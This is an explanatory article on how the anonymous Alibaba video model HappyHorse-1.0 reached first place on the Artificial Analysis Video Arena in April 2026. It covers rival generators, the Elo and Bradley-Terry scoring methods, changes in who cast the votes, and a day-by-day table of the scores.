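# HappyHorse-1.0: how an anonymous AI video model reached first place on the Artificial Analysis Video Arena

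## AI video generators and their rivals in spring 2026

HappyHorse-1.0 is an AI model that generates short video clips. On 7 April 2026 it appeared, without a developer's name, in the Video Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between two clips without knowing which models made them. According to *Why HappyHorse-1.0 Hit #1 on the AI Video Leaderboard*, a blog post by the software vendor Cutout.pro, it ranked first within hours both for clips made from text and for clips made from an image. Outsiders spent three days guessing who had built it. On 10 April the Chinese internet company Alibaba told the news service Yicai that the model was its own, as Lv and Chen reported in *Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Viral AI Video Model HappyHorse* (2026).

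### What a video generator does

A video generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a clip a few seconds long. Many also accept pictures, sound or existing video as guidance. Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, was one of the strongest in early 2026. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a paper by the company's Seed research team, reports that the model accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, and produces 4 to 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p (480 or 720 pixels on the shorter side).

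In text-to-video, the model gets only words and has to invent everything in the picture. In image-to-video, it starts from an image, usually with a prompt about what should happen next. The technical difference can be small. *SkyReels-V4* (2026), from Skywork AI, describes a model that reads a mask along with the prompt. The mask is a grid with ones for the parts of the video the user has supplied and zeros for the parts the model must fill in. For text-to-video, every entry is zero. For image-to-video, the entries for the first frame are one and the rest are zero. If the entries for the first several frames are one, the same model extends an existing clip.

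For users, text-to-video and image-to-video are quite different tasks. With a text prompt, the model decides how the scene looks, while an image fixes the appearance of a face or product in advance and the model has to keep it recognisable as it moves.

Most current generators are diffusion models, and the newer ones use a Transformer. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise that has been mixed into real videos. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The Transformer is the neural network that removes the noise. It computes how each small piece of the video should depend on the others, so that a hand in one frame matches the same hand two seconds later. SkyReels V4 uses a variant called flow matching. Its training mixes a compressed clip *z* with noise *ε* to give *tz* + (1 − *t*)*ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict *z* −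 *ε*, the direction from the noise to the clip.

Earlier systems handled picture and sound one at a time, and the SkyReels team lists what tended to go wrong: audio out of step with the picture, lips that did not match the speech, and lower quality in both. Generating them together is hard partly because they run at different rates. In SkyReels V4, five seconds of video become 21 compressed frames, while five seconds of audio become 218 units. The model has one branch for picture and another for sound, which exchange information at every layer, and it rescales the audio's timeline by 21/218 to align the two. Skywork trained the audio branch from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, mostly speech, before training the two branches together.

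A company can get good at generating either video or sound well before the other. When ByteDance had evaluators score six models on text-to-video, its older Seedance 1.5 came last for motion, with 2.39 out of 5, but second for audio quality. The Video Arena has four rankings, because it separates clips with sound from those without, and text-to-video from image-to-video. A model can lead one ranking without leading the others. On 18 March 2026, SkyReels V4 was first in text-to-video with sound, second in silent text-to-video, fourth in image-to-video with sound and seventh in silent image-to-video.

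### The competing models

Most of HappyHorse's main competitors were less than three months old when it appeared.

| Model | Maker | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Google DeepMind | 2025 |
| grok-imagine-video | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 28 January 2026 (for developers) |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | early February 2026 (in China) |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform | early February 2026 |
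| SkyReels V4 | Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun | February 2026 (technical paper) |
| PixVerse V6 | PixVerse | 30 March 2026 |

Veo 3.1 is the exception. *Native Audio-Visual Alignment for Generation* (2026), a research paper on generating sound and picture together, lists it in the bibliography with a date of 2025.

The newer models look similar in their published specifications. Kling 3.0 makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound in several languages and accents, according to Kuaishou's announcement, carried by Bernama as *KLING AI LAUNCHES 3.0 MODEL* (2026). Seedance 2.0 and SkyReels V4 also have a 15-second limit. xAI's model has the same limit when developers use its paid API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, according to the newsletter The Batch's *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. PixVerse (2026) announced that V6 generates picture and sound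 at the same time and can turn one prompt into a short film with several shots.

Xie Siyuan, managing director of the investment firm Shanghai Yijing Capital, told Lv and Chen that the core capabilities of the leading generators were converging, and that competition had moved to computing power, data and the ability to keep improving. The specifications fit that view, and they give buyers little basis for choosing a generator other than how its clips look.

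Alibaba already had its own line of video models, called Wan. The SkyReels team classifies Wan 2.1 and 2.2 as open-source models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and run, and Wan 2.6 as a closed commercial model. Alibaba had also backed a competitor, PixVerse, whose news page carries a January 2026 headline that begins "Alibaba-backed PixVerse".

By April 2026, Chinese companies held the top four places in the Video Arena's ranking for text-to-video without audio. *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a developer's post on dev.to, reproduces the table for 8 April, with HappyHorse first, followed by Seedance 2.0, SkyReels V4 and Kling 3.0. Alibaba later identified itself as HappyHorse's developer.

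That hold was recent. In late January xAI's model had led the Video Arena in both text-to-video and image-to-video, and xAI printed the text-to-video ranking near the top of its launch post, *Grok Imagine API* (2026). Chinese models were also strong on the other big public ranking of video models, Arena.AI, but their hold looked weaker there. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley created Arena.AI, which also relies on votes between anonymous clips. On 8 April, Seedance 2.0 was first in its text-to-video ranking, but three versions of Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro took places two to five. Only eight points separated those four, less than the margin of error on most of their scores, so their order is uncertain. In image-to-video, xAI's model was second.

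### Sora's closure and the dispute over Seedance 2.0

On 24 March, two weeks before HappyHorse appeared, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos, AP (2026) reported. Sora was the best-known American product in the field. OpenAI had shown the first Sora model in early 2024 and launched the app in September 2025. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It had also drawn complaints about deepfakes, and OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after families and an actors' union objected.

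Money seems to have been a major reason for OpenAI's decision to close Sora. In *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, The Batch put Sora's running costs at an estimated $1 million a day and said its daily users had dropped from about a million at launch to under 500,000. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had licensed more than 200 characters for use in AI video and agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Sora was still running when HappyHorse arrived. Its app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September for the end of the API, according to the company's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

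SkyReels V4 was already first in text-to-video with sound on 18 March, six days before OpenAI announced its exit. Lv and Chen date the rise of Chinese models in the rankings from that announcement, which the order of events doesn't quite support. Sora had also not been near the top of the Video Arena for some time. In the January ranking that xAI printed, Sora 2 Pro was ninth and Sora 2 twelfth. OpenAI's exit did leave customers looking for another supplier.

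Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China, a clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt spread widely, and Hollywood studios objected. Disney took the first formal action, sending ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over videos with recognisable elements of Marvel and Star Wars, and ByteDance replied that it would strengthen its safeguards without explaining how, according to IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), a summary from a European Union advice service. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent its own letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the association's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

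In mid-March, ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0. The Information first reported the pause, which Reuters could not confirm at the time (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026). A day later, people close to the company confirmed it to Caixin (*ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute*, 2026).

ByteDance soon ended the pause, adding Seedance 2.0 to its video-editing app, CapCut, while OpenAI was still preparing to close Sora. The model was available to paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions. The CapCut version blocks input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. The Batch pointed out in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that it was unclear whether the same restrictions applied when people used the model through other companies' services, and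 that the studios' complaint remained unresolved.

### Artificial Analysis and its readers

The Video Arena belongs to Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips underneath. It was founded by Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron, who had worked in strategy consulting on data centres and technology companies. Its backers include the AI researcher Andrew Ng and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The company calls itself independent, and its website lists organisations that have cited its work, including OpenAI, Google, J.P. Morgan, the *Financial Times* and the US Federal Reserve. That list is promotional, but the company's work also gets plenty of attention elsewhere. The technology podcast Latent Space opened the year with *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with both founders,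 although its host, Shawn Wang, is also one of the company's backers.

An outside ranking is useful because video companies otherwise mostly evaluate their own models. ByteDance built SeedVideoBench 2.0, and its own Seedance 2.0 came first on every measure of picture and sound. Skywork built SkyReels-VABench, with more than 2,000 prompts and 50 professional evaluators, and reported that its own SkyReels V4 significantly outperformed commercial systems. Both tests may have been honest, but each company picked the prompts, criteria and competitors, and the two sets of results are hard to compare. Artificial Analysis puts models from many companies through the same comparisons, with the public as judges.

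Price also matters to developers, and those who expect to generate thousands of clips may well prefer a lower-ranked model that costs much less. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists each model's score, its release month, and the price its maker charges for a minute of 1080p video. Two models from the software company Lightricks are listed at $2.40 and $3.60 a minute. In April, outside providers charged $0.30 per second for 720p video with sound from Seedance 2.0, or $4.50 for a clip of the maximum length.

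The companies use the rankings in their marketing. When xAI launched its API, it plotted its Artificial Analysis score against price and speed. PixVerse published a news item on 28 February saying that its previous model, V5.6, ranked second, and twelve days later it announced what it called Asia's largest funding round in AI video generation. There is no evidence that the ranking brought in the money, but investors have few public figures for comparing companies whose products promise roughly the same thing, and a high rank on a leaderboard the companies do not run is one of them.

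## How the Video Arena turns votes into a ranking

### A single vote

Artificial Analysis chooses a prompt, and two models each make a clip from it. For image-to-video, both models also start from the same picture. The voter sees the two clips without the models' names and picks one. On its public voting page in January 2026, Artificial Analysis invited visitors to vote to reveal which model they preferred, so the names appeared only after the choice.

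Each vote records a win for one model and a loss for the other, but not why the voter chose that clip or how close the choice was. A vote from someone who barely noticed a difference counts as much as one from someone who saw a sixth finger in the losing clip.

*GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ranking run by the University of Waterloo in which visitors can reject both results or call a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. The shortcuts on Artificial Analysis' page included no option for a tie, but this should matter little over many votes, because people who see no difference will pick each model about equally often.

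Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation out of the vote, so being well known gave Google and ByteDance no advantage over HappyHorse, whose developer was unknown. Artificial Analysis had already used the format for still images. When its image leaderboard launched in 2024, the scores were based on more than 45,000 votes, and anyone who cast 30 got a personal ranking of the models.

### Separate scores for silent clips and clips with sound

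Voters never compare a silent clip with one that has sound, because they would be judging the presence of sound as much as the picture. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, as it stood on 3 December 2026, gives each category its own pool of scores, and a vote in one pool has no effect on the others.

A model's scores in two categories can't be compared. On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave HappyHorse 1357 points in silent text-to-video and only 1211 with sound, yet its lead over Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) was slightly larger with sound. Kling had 1250 points in the silent category and 1093 with sound, so HappyHorse led by 107 points in the first and 118 in the second.

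Each pool has its own zero point, which has no meaning outside that pool. In June, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro was fixed at 1000 in the pool for text-to-video with sound, and every other model's score was measured relative to it. Adding 200 points to every score in the pool would not change the ranking or its predictions.

### From votes to Elo scores

Elo scores were invented for chess players. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other:

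P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 50%. The number 400 sets the scale, so a model 400 points ahead should win ten votes for every one it loses. Most gaps near the top of the Video Arena are far smaller.

| Gap in points | Share of votes for the higher-scoring model | Direct votes needed to tell the two apart |
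|---|---|---|
| 14 | 52.0% | about 2,400 |
| 60 | 58.5% | about 130 |
| 84 | 61.9% | about 70 |

HappyHorse led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points in silent text-to-video on 16 June. That is a large lead for a first-placed model, but voters would still choose the Seedance clip almost four times in ten. With a lead of 14 points, the vote on any single pair of clips is close to a coin toss.

Two methods can turn the votes into scores. The original Elo method processes the contests one at a time. After each contest, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The update is R′ = R + K(S − E), where R and R′ are a model's scores before and after the contest, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the model's chance of winning, calculated from the two models' scores before the contest, and K is a step size that the organiser picks. With K at 20, a model rated 1200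 gains 7.2 points if it beats one rated 1100 and drops 12.8 if it loses.

This works for chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but is awkward for AI models. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same votes give different final scores if they arrive in a different order. The choice of K matters too. A study described in University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system.

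The alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula but fits all the votes at once. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of W_ij × log P(i preferred to j) over all pairs of models, where W_ij is the number of times voters chose model i over model j. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result, and there is no need to choose a value for K.

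If there are only two models, and A wins 76 of 130 votes and B wins 54, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 400 × log10(76/54), or 59 points. With twenty models, no set of scores will match every pair's results exactly. The best-fitting scores are those for which each model's predicted number of wins, added up over all its opponents, equals its actual total.

The fit also uses indirect evidence. Suppose A beats a third model, C, in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points, and B beats C in about 56%, a lead of 40. The fit then predicts that A will beat B 58.5% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two. That prediction depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's strength. If A were good at faces and B at fast motion, and the prompts against C mostly showed faces, the prediction would be inaccurate.

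Artificial Analysis now fits all its votes with a Bradley-Terry model and recomputes the scores every hour. In the spring, it described the system on its leaderboards only as Elo based on votes and didn't name the fitting method. Bradley-Terry was already common in the field. LMArena, a rival platform, also uses it in its open-source ranking code, *Arena-Rank*.

### How a newcomer can lead within hours

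It takes surprisingly few votes to find out that a new model is strong, so HappyHorse's rise within hours is not suspicious in itself, even though its rivals had been collecting votes for weeks or months.

Suppose voters prefer the newcomer to the previous leader 58.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 60 rating points. With *n* votes, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is about 98/√*n* percentage points. At 130 votes, that is 8.6 percentage points, about the same as the newcomer's 8.5-point lead over an even split. So about 130 direct votes are enough to distinguish a typical result from a tie. But by chance, the newcomer will do a little worse than 58.5% about half the time, and the result will then be inconclusive. The arena would need about 270 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

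A contest with any of the older models helps to place the newcomer, not just one with the previous leader, because the older models already have fairly precise scores. Very uneven contests are less useful because the stronger model is expected to win. A vote between models 300 points apart carries about half as much information as one between equals.

Adding a new model also has little effect on existing scores. On 6 April, the day before HappyHorse appeared, Seedance 2.0 led silent text-to-video with 1274 points, according to the software vendor Magic Hour (2026). Ten weeks later it was second, behind HappyHorse, with 1273.

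A new model's early score is still much less certain than the scores around it. When two models are nearly evenly matched, one Elo point changes the expected share of votes by 0.144 percentage points. After *n* votes, the 95% confidence interval (the range of scores consistent with the votes) is therefore roughly ±680/√*n* points, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

| Votes for one model | Approximate 95% interval |
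|---|---|
| 130 | ±60 |
| 500 | ±30 |
| 1,000 | ±22 |
| 5,000 | ±10 |

One score reported for HappyHorse had an interval of ±11 points at 5,062 votes, while the rough formula gives ±9.6. A difference of about this size is to be expected for a top-ranked model, because many of its contests were lopsided. If HappyHorse won three quarters of its votes against the whole field, the calculation gives ±11. The formula is also close for other scores. On 24 August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed HappyHorse at ±7 on 8,350 votes, and the formula gives ±7.5.

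These are large samples for this kind of test. GenAI Arena's first text-to-video ranking, which compared several models, rested on 1,568 votes in total.

Each model's score has its own interval, so comparing two models means combining their intervals. If each is ±10 and the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(10² + 10²), or about ±14. A lead of 60 points is well outside that margin, while a lead of 14 is right at its edge. The leaderboard shows this uncertainty as a range of ranks next to each model's place. In June, HappyHorse and Seedance 2.0 both had 1211 points in text-to-video with sound, and both had a range of first to second. Sora 2's December version was ninth, with a range of seventh to thirteenth.

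Artificial Analysis also kept models off its charts until they had enough votes, as its page *Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* noted on 16 April, though the page didn't give the threshold. Without a minimum, the leader would often be a new model that had been lucky in its first few dozen contests. Jason Mars, a co-author of the Michigan study, compared this with a new chess player who beats a grandmaster: "You need many, many games to know what the truth is."

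### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for random variation in which votes came in, and it treats each vote as independent. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its intervals may be slightly too narrow if votes from the same person or on the same prompt are correlated.

Votes from the same person are probably correlated. Someone who likes saturated colours will tend to favour the same few models, so thirty votes from that person contain less information than one vote each from thirty people. If every voter casts 30 votes, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, a standard correction makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide, so ±10 becomes ±16. The vote count and correlation here are illustrative, because Artificial Analysis has not published the real figures. With a margin of ±16, a 60-point lead would still be clear, but a 14-point lead would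 not.

Repeated votes on the same prompt cause a similar problem. The current silent text-to-video test has 500 prompts, so 5,000 votes on a model come to about ten per prompt. Artificial Analysis requests the same random seed every time if a model allows it, which suggests that voters on a given prompt see the same stored clip. If that clip is unusually good by chance, all ten or so votes will reflect the same lucky result.

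Until the autumn of 2026, the intervals also seem to have left out the uncertainty in every other model's score, which the methodology lists as a recent addition. Including it can make the intervals much wider. On 26 October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the leaderboard for image-to-video with sound, gave HappyHorse ±17 on 3,501 votes, where the rough formula gives only ±11.5. Part of the extra width probably comes from the model fixed at 1000, because its own position is uncertain and fixing it passes that uncertainty on to all the others. The April intervals fit the simpler calculation, so they were probably somewhat too narrow.

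This kind of interval doesn't measure how closely the voters and prompts resemble the models' intended users and uses. A million votes would bring the margin under one point but wouldn't correct for a badly chosen set of prompts.

### Who cast the votes in April

When HappyHorse debuted, Artificial Analysis attributed its scores to the public. The Kling page of 16 April credits "responses from users" in the Video Arena, and the leaderboards of 16 June and 24 August both refer to "blind user votes". By 26 October, the company instead attributed the votes to "our validated private evaluators", people it had screened. Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* used nearly the same words on 26 November.

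It is harder to tell when the practice changed. According to the October leaderboard, the silent ratings included public votes only if they were cast before 1 January 2026, and the ratings with sound included no public votes. HappyHorse arrived in April, so under those rules no public votes on its clips counted. Either Artificial Analysis counted public votes in the spring and removed them in the autumn, or it stopped counting them at New Year and left the old wording on its pages for months.

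The vote counts fit the first explanation better, at least for clips with sound. In image-to-video with sound, the same models' vote totals fell by more than half between August and October.

| Model | Score, 24 August | Votes | Score, 26 October | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1084 | 8,350 | 1042 | 3,501 |
| Veo 3.1 | 1084 | 8,428 | 1028 | 3,499 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 1072 | 14,773 | 1000 (fixed) | 5,211 |
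| PixVerse V6 | 1065 | 9,734 | 1024 | 3,451 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | 1060 | 15,075 | 1016 | 4,953 |

The silent scores support the opposite conclusion. Google's Gemini Omni Flash led silent image-to-video with 1365 points in August and 1368 in October, and MiniMax H3, an open-weights model, rose from 1346 to 1356. Both models came out well after New Year. If public votes had made up much of their vote totals, discarding them should have changed the scores more, unless the public and the private evaluators had almost the same taste. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The vote totals with sound could also have dropped because Artificial Analysis replaced the clips, and its current rules discard votes on a model's earlier clips when the model moves to a new host.

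HappyHorse's first-place scores were presented as the result of public votes, and they may have been, but the company's later account leaves room for doubt. If the votes came from a screened panel instead, it would have been much harder for fans or employees to push the model up than on an open web page.

### The method by December 2026

By 3 December, public votes no longer counted towards any video rankings. Anyone could still vote in the arena, but the scores came entirely from the private evaluators.

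In text-to-video sessions, about one in five comparisons is a check, a pair with a strong consensus on which clip is better. If an evaluator fails these checks, Artificial Analysis throws out the whole session. Evaluators can't vote until both clips have played for at least eight seconds. The clips play at full size in a single player, and the evaluator switches between them. Short hints point out what the prompt is meant to test, such as lip movement or the physics of a falling object. For clips with sound, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to use headphones and evens out the volume so that a model can't win by being louder.

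Artificial Analysis also rebuilt the prompts. It sorts them into ten use cases, such as advertising or live-action film, and by which of ten abilities they test, such as human anatomy or camera control. Text-to-video tests and image-to-video tests with sound sample evenly across the combinations, while silent image-to-video tests still draw prompts at random from the full set. People at the company write the prompts to be difficult and retire them when they no longer reveal differences between the models.

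The clips are now 10 seconds long and up to 1080p, at 24 frames per second where the model allows it. Artificial Analysis doesn't enlarge the output of models that can't reach 1080p. In April the company quoted speed and price for a 5-second clip at 720p, but it didn't say whether the arena clips had the same settings. On the 26 October leaderboard, it announced 1080p videos for silent image-to-video and the new image-to-video prompts as still to come, so those changes were made between then and 3 December. It had already labeled the new text-to-video test version 2.1 by 26 October.

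Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) is now the model fixed at 1000 for text-to-video. In October, it already had that role for image-to-video with sound, having replaced Seedance 1.5 pro.

### Why old and new scores don't match

Correcting for the new fixed point isn't enough to make the August and October scores comparable, because something else changed too. Kling had 1072 points in image-to-video with sound in August, so moving it to 1000 should have lowered every model's score by 72 points. That would have taken HappyHorse from 1084 to 1012, but its October score was 1042, 30 points higher than expected.

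The other 30 points came from the votes and whatever else had changed in the test. HappyHorse's score fell by 42 points between the two dates, but its lead over Kling grew from 12 points to 42, which raised its expected share of votes against Kling from about 52% to 56%. PixVerse V6 went from 7 points behind Kling to 24 ahead.

The rating gap between two models can change even if the models don't. Careless voters pull every win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of voters clicked at random, a true gap of 84 points would shrink to about 67, and removing those voters would restore it. Harder prompts probably widen the gaps too, since the strongest models all handle easy requests well. Longer clips give faces more time to become distorted, which would hurt some models more than others.

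A score from April 2026 is therefore comparable only with scores from the same category and about the same date. Looking at which models ranked above HappyHorse on each list, and by how much, is a safer way to track it over a longer period, but this still mixes changes in the models with changes in the test.

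## HappyHorse-1.0's scores in its first days

On 7 April 2026, Artificial Analysis posted on X that it had added a new model, HappyHorse-1.0, to the Video Arena. It called the model "pseudonymous" and showed sample clips beside others from Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 Pro, grok-imagine-video and PixVerse V6. *Happy Horse 1.0* reproduces the leaderboard from the next day, which lists the model's creator only as "HappyHorse".

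Some accounts date the debut to 8 April or "April 7–8". The time difference probably explains most of the discrepancy. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco, so anything Artificial Analysis posted after 9 a.m. San Francisco time on Tuesday, 7 April, reached Chinese readers on Wednesday. *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* (Camille, 2026) dates the post to 7 April. Two Chinese outlets also put the debut on Tuesday. Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind* places it in the evening, and Wallstreetcn's *Mysterious "Happy Horse" Dominates Leaderboard, Crushing Seedance 2.0* (2026) places it late at night.

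Dora (2026) writes in *HappyHorse-1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* that the model appeared "over the weekend", which would be 4 or 5 April, but it was not yet in the public ranking on Monday 6 April. Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the public ranking made that day, lists 58 models, with Seedance 2.0 first at 1356 points, PixVerse V6 second at 1339, and no HappyHorse. HappyHorse may already have been collecting votes but not yet had enough to be listed.

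### What the voters were comparing

Machine Heart published five of the prompts behind the HappyHorse clips that were circulating. In one, a hula hoop spins on a child's waist, climbs to the chest, drops to the knees and clatters to the floor, and the child picks it up to try again. A video generator can get this wrong in many ways, such as letting the hoop pass through the child's body or ending the clip before the child picks it up.

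Another prompt asks for a cat that stares at its distorted reflection in a chrome toaster and taps the metal with its paw, while the reflection taps back. It also asks for the sound of the taps and a confused meow. Voters can judge whether the paw and its reflection move together even without sound, but they need sound to judge whether each tap is heard when the paw touches the metal.

Machine Heart credits these examples to extensive testing by the community, but HappyHorse had no public API, so outsiders had no obvious way to generate clips. Artificial Analysis is a more likely source. Ding wrote in the Bloomberg report *Alibaba claims viral Happy Horse AI model in latest breakthrough* that samples posted by the testing company showed HappyHorse doing well against Seedance, but that Bloomberg couldn't verify where the videos came from. A few selected clips are weak evidence anyway, so the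 case for HappyHorse depends on the votes.

### The scores, day by day

Artificial Analysis updates its leaderboard as votes come in, so the April scores survive mainly in copies that other people made. Several of these copies came from companies that sell access to AI models. Dora writes for WaveSpeed, Anna (2026) wrote *What is HappyHorse-1.0?* for CometAPI, and fal (2026) published its copy while advertising HappyHorse's arrival on its own service.

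Their opinions of the model deserve some caution, but the copied scores look accurate because its rivals' scores hardly vary between copies. In silent text-to-video, SkyReels V4 always scores between 1243 and 1245, and Kling 3.0 Pro between 1241 and 1244. Seedance 2.0 scores 1273 or 1274 in every copy except Camille's, which is undated and gives 1269.

Wilson's *An Anonymous Model Just Took #1* gives the earliest scores, from the first few hours. Dora followed up the first comparison with *Why Is HappyHorse-1.0 Suddenly #1 on Video Leaderboard?*, and Cutout.pro's *HappyHorse-1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives figures for 10 April. The last row of the table comes from *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, which is undated but appeared while OpenAI was preparing to close Sora. Each cell gives HappyHorse's score and then Seedance 2.0's, and a dash marks a missing figure.

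| Date | Silent text-to-video | Silent image-to-video | Text-to-video with sound | Image-to-video with sound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 1332 / – | 1391 / – | – | – | Wilson |
| 8 April | 1333 / 1273 | 1392 / 1355 | 1205 / 1219 | 1161 / 1162 | Dora |
| About 8 April | 1347 / 1273 | – | – | – | Machine Heart |
| 8 April | 1355 / 1273 | – | – | – | *Happy Horse 1.0* |
| About 9 April | 1357 / 1273 | 1402 / 1355 | 1215 / 1220 | 1160 / 1158 | Dora |
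| 10 April | 1374 / 1273 | – | 1233 / 1223 | 1162 / 1163 | Cutout.pro |
| 11 April | 1387 / 1274 | 1414 / 1357 | 1236 / – | – | Anna |
| About 11 April | 1387 / 1274 | 1415 / 1358 | 1236 / 1224 | 1163 / 1165 | Cutout.pro |
| 13 April | 1381 / 1274 | – | 1238 / 1224 | – | fal |
| Later in April | – | – | – | 1168 / 1182 | *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* |

Some dates are approximate. CrePal's *HappyHorse-1.0 vs Seedance 2.0* gives 9 April for the silent scores of 1357 and 1402, but Wallstreetcn printed both in an article dated 8 April, so HappyHorse had probably reached them by then. The order of the figures for 8 April is uncertain. Cutout.pro dates its second set of scores only to "mid-April", but they match Anna's to within a point, so they are probably from about the same day.

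### A clear lead without sound

There was never much doubt that HappyHorse led in silent text-to-video. On 8 April it had 1355 points (±11) from 5,062 votes, while Seedance 2.0 had 1273 (±8) from 8,130 votes. The gap was 82 points, with a margin of error of about ±14. Even if the true intervals were twice as wide as the published ones, HappyHorse would have been clearly ahead.

The other leading models had similar scores. Machine Heart pointed out that only about 70 points separated second place from nineteenth, slightly less than HappyHorse's lead over second. fal's table for 13 April shows a similar pattern, with HappyHorse 107 points ahead of Seedance in second place (1274), and Seedance 65 points ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast in fifteenth (1209). Seedance had been first for only five days when HappyHorse displaced it.

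The result was also a large jump for Alibaba, although nobody outside the company could yet be certain that the model was Alibaba's. Ding reported that the company's Wan models had peaked some 20 places lower. *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* (Dora, 2026) lists Wan 2.6 at 1189 in silent text-to-video, 144 points below HappyHorse's score at the time. With a gap of that size, voters would choose HappyHorse's clip over Wan 2.6's about 70% of the time.

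HappyHorse's lead was smaller in silent image-to-video. On 8 April it had 1392 points, followed by Seedance with 1355, PixVerse V6 with 1338, grok-imagine-video with 1333 and Kling 3.0 Omni with 1297. By 11 April it was 57 points ahead of Seedance, with an interval of ±6 based on 14,136 votes.

Wallstreetcn called 1402 a record for the image-to-video ranking. HappyHorse scored higher in image-to-video than in text-to-video, but the two categories have separate scales, and Seedance also scored about 80 points higher in image-to-video. The difference therefore doesn't support Camille's inference that HappyHorse was especially good at following a reference image. On 8 April, HappyHorse's lead over Seedance was larger in text-to-video (60 points) than in image-to-video (37 points).

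### A near tie with sound

With sound, HappyHorse and Seedance traded first and second place. In text-to-video, Seedance led by 14 points on 8 April and by 5 about a day later. HappyHorse was ahead by 10 points by 10 April and by 14 on 13 April. A Cutout.pro heading on 10 April ranked Seedance first and HappyHorse second, even though it gave Seedance 1223 points and HappyHorse 1233.

HappyHorse and Seedance were even closer in image-to-video with sound. Seedance led by one point on 8 April, HappyHorse by two about a day later, and Seedance by one again on 10 April. Artificial Analysis would have needed roughly 460,000 direct votes between the two models to show reliably that a one-point gap was real. It had far fewer in April. Seedance later led by 14 points, still about the margin of error.

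HappyHorse's first place was therefore secure only for video without sound. Some coverage made this distinction. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026) ranked the model first for silent video and level with Seedance for video with sound.

On 8 April, Dora attributed Seedance's 14-point lead in text-to-video with sound to its design, in which one branch of the network generates the picture and another generates the sound. Two days later, HappyHorse was ahead. Seedance's design may well help with sound, but such a small, brief lead was poor evidence of this because it may not have reflected a real difference between the models.

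HappyHorse's place in the top two was much safer. When Seedance led HappyHorse by 1182 points to 1168 in image-to-video with sound, SkyReels V4 was third with 1091. HappyHorse's 77-point lead over SkyReels V4 was bigger than its lead over Seedance in silent image-to-video.

### Why the scores kept moving

A single vote moves a new model's score much more than an established one's. In evenly matched contests, one vote changes the score by about 0.7 points after 500 votes but only 0.07 after 5,000.

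HappyHorse also seems to have appeared in far more contests than Seedance, its main rival. In silent text-to-video, its vote count rose from 5,062 on 8 April to about 7,900 on 10 April, according to Cutout.pro, and Anna gives 13,528 for 11 April. Seedance gained only about 300 votes between 8 and 10 April. Nearly all of the change in the gap between their scores came from HappyHorse's score, because Seedance's stayed at 1273 or 1274.

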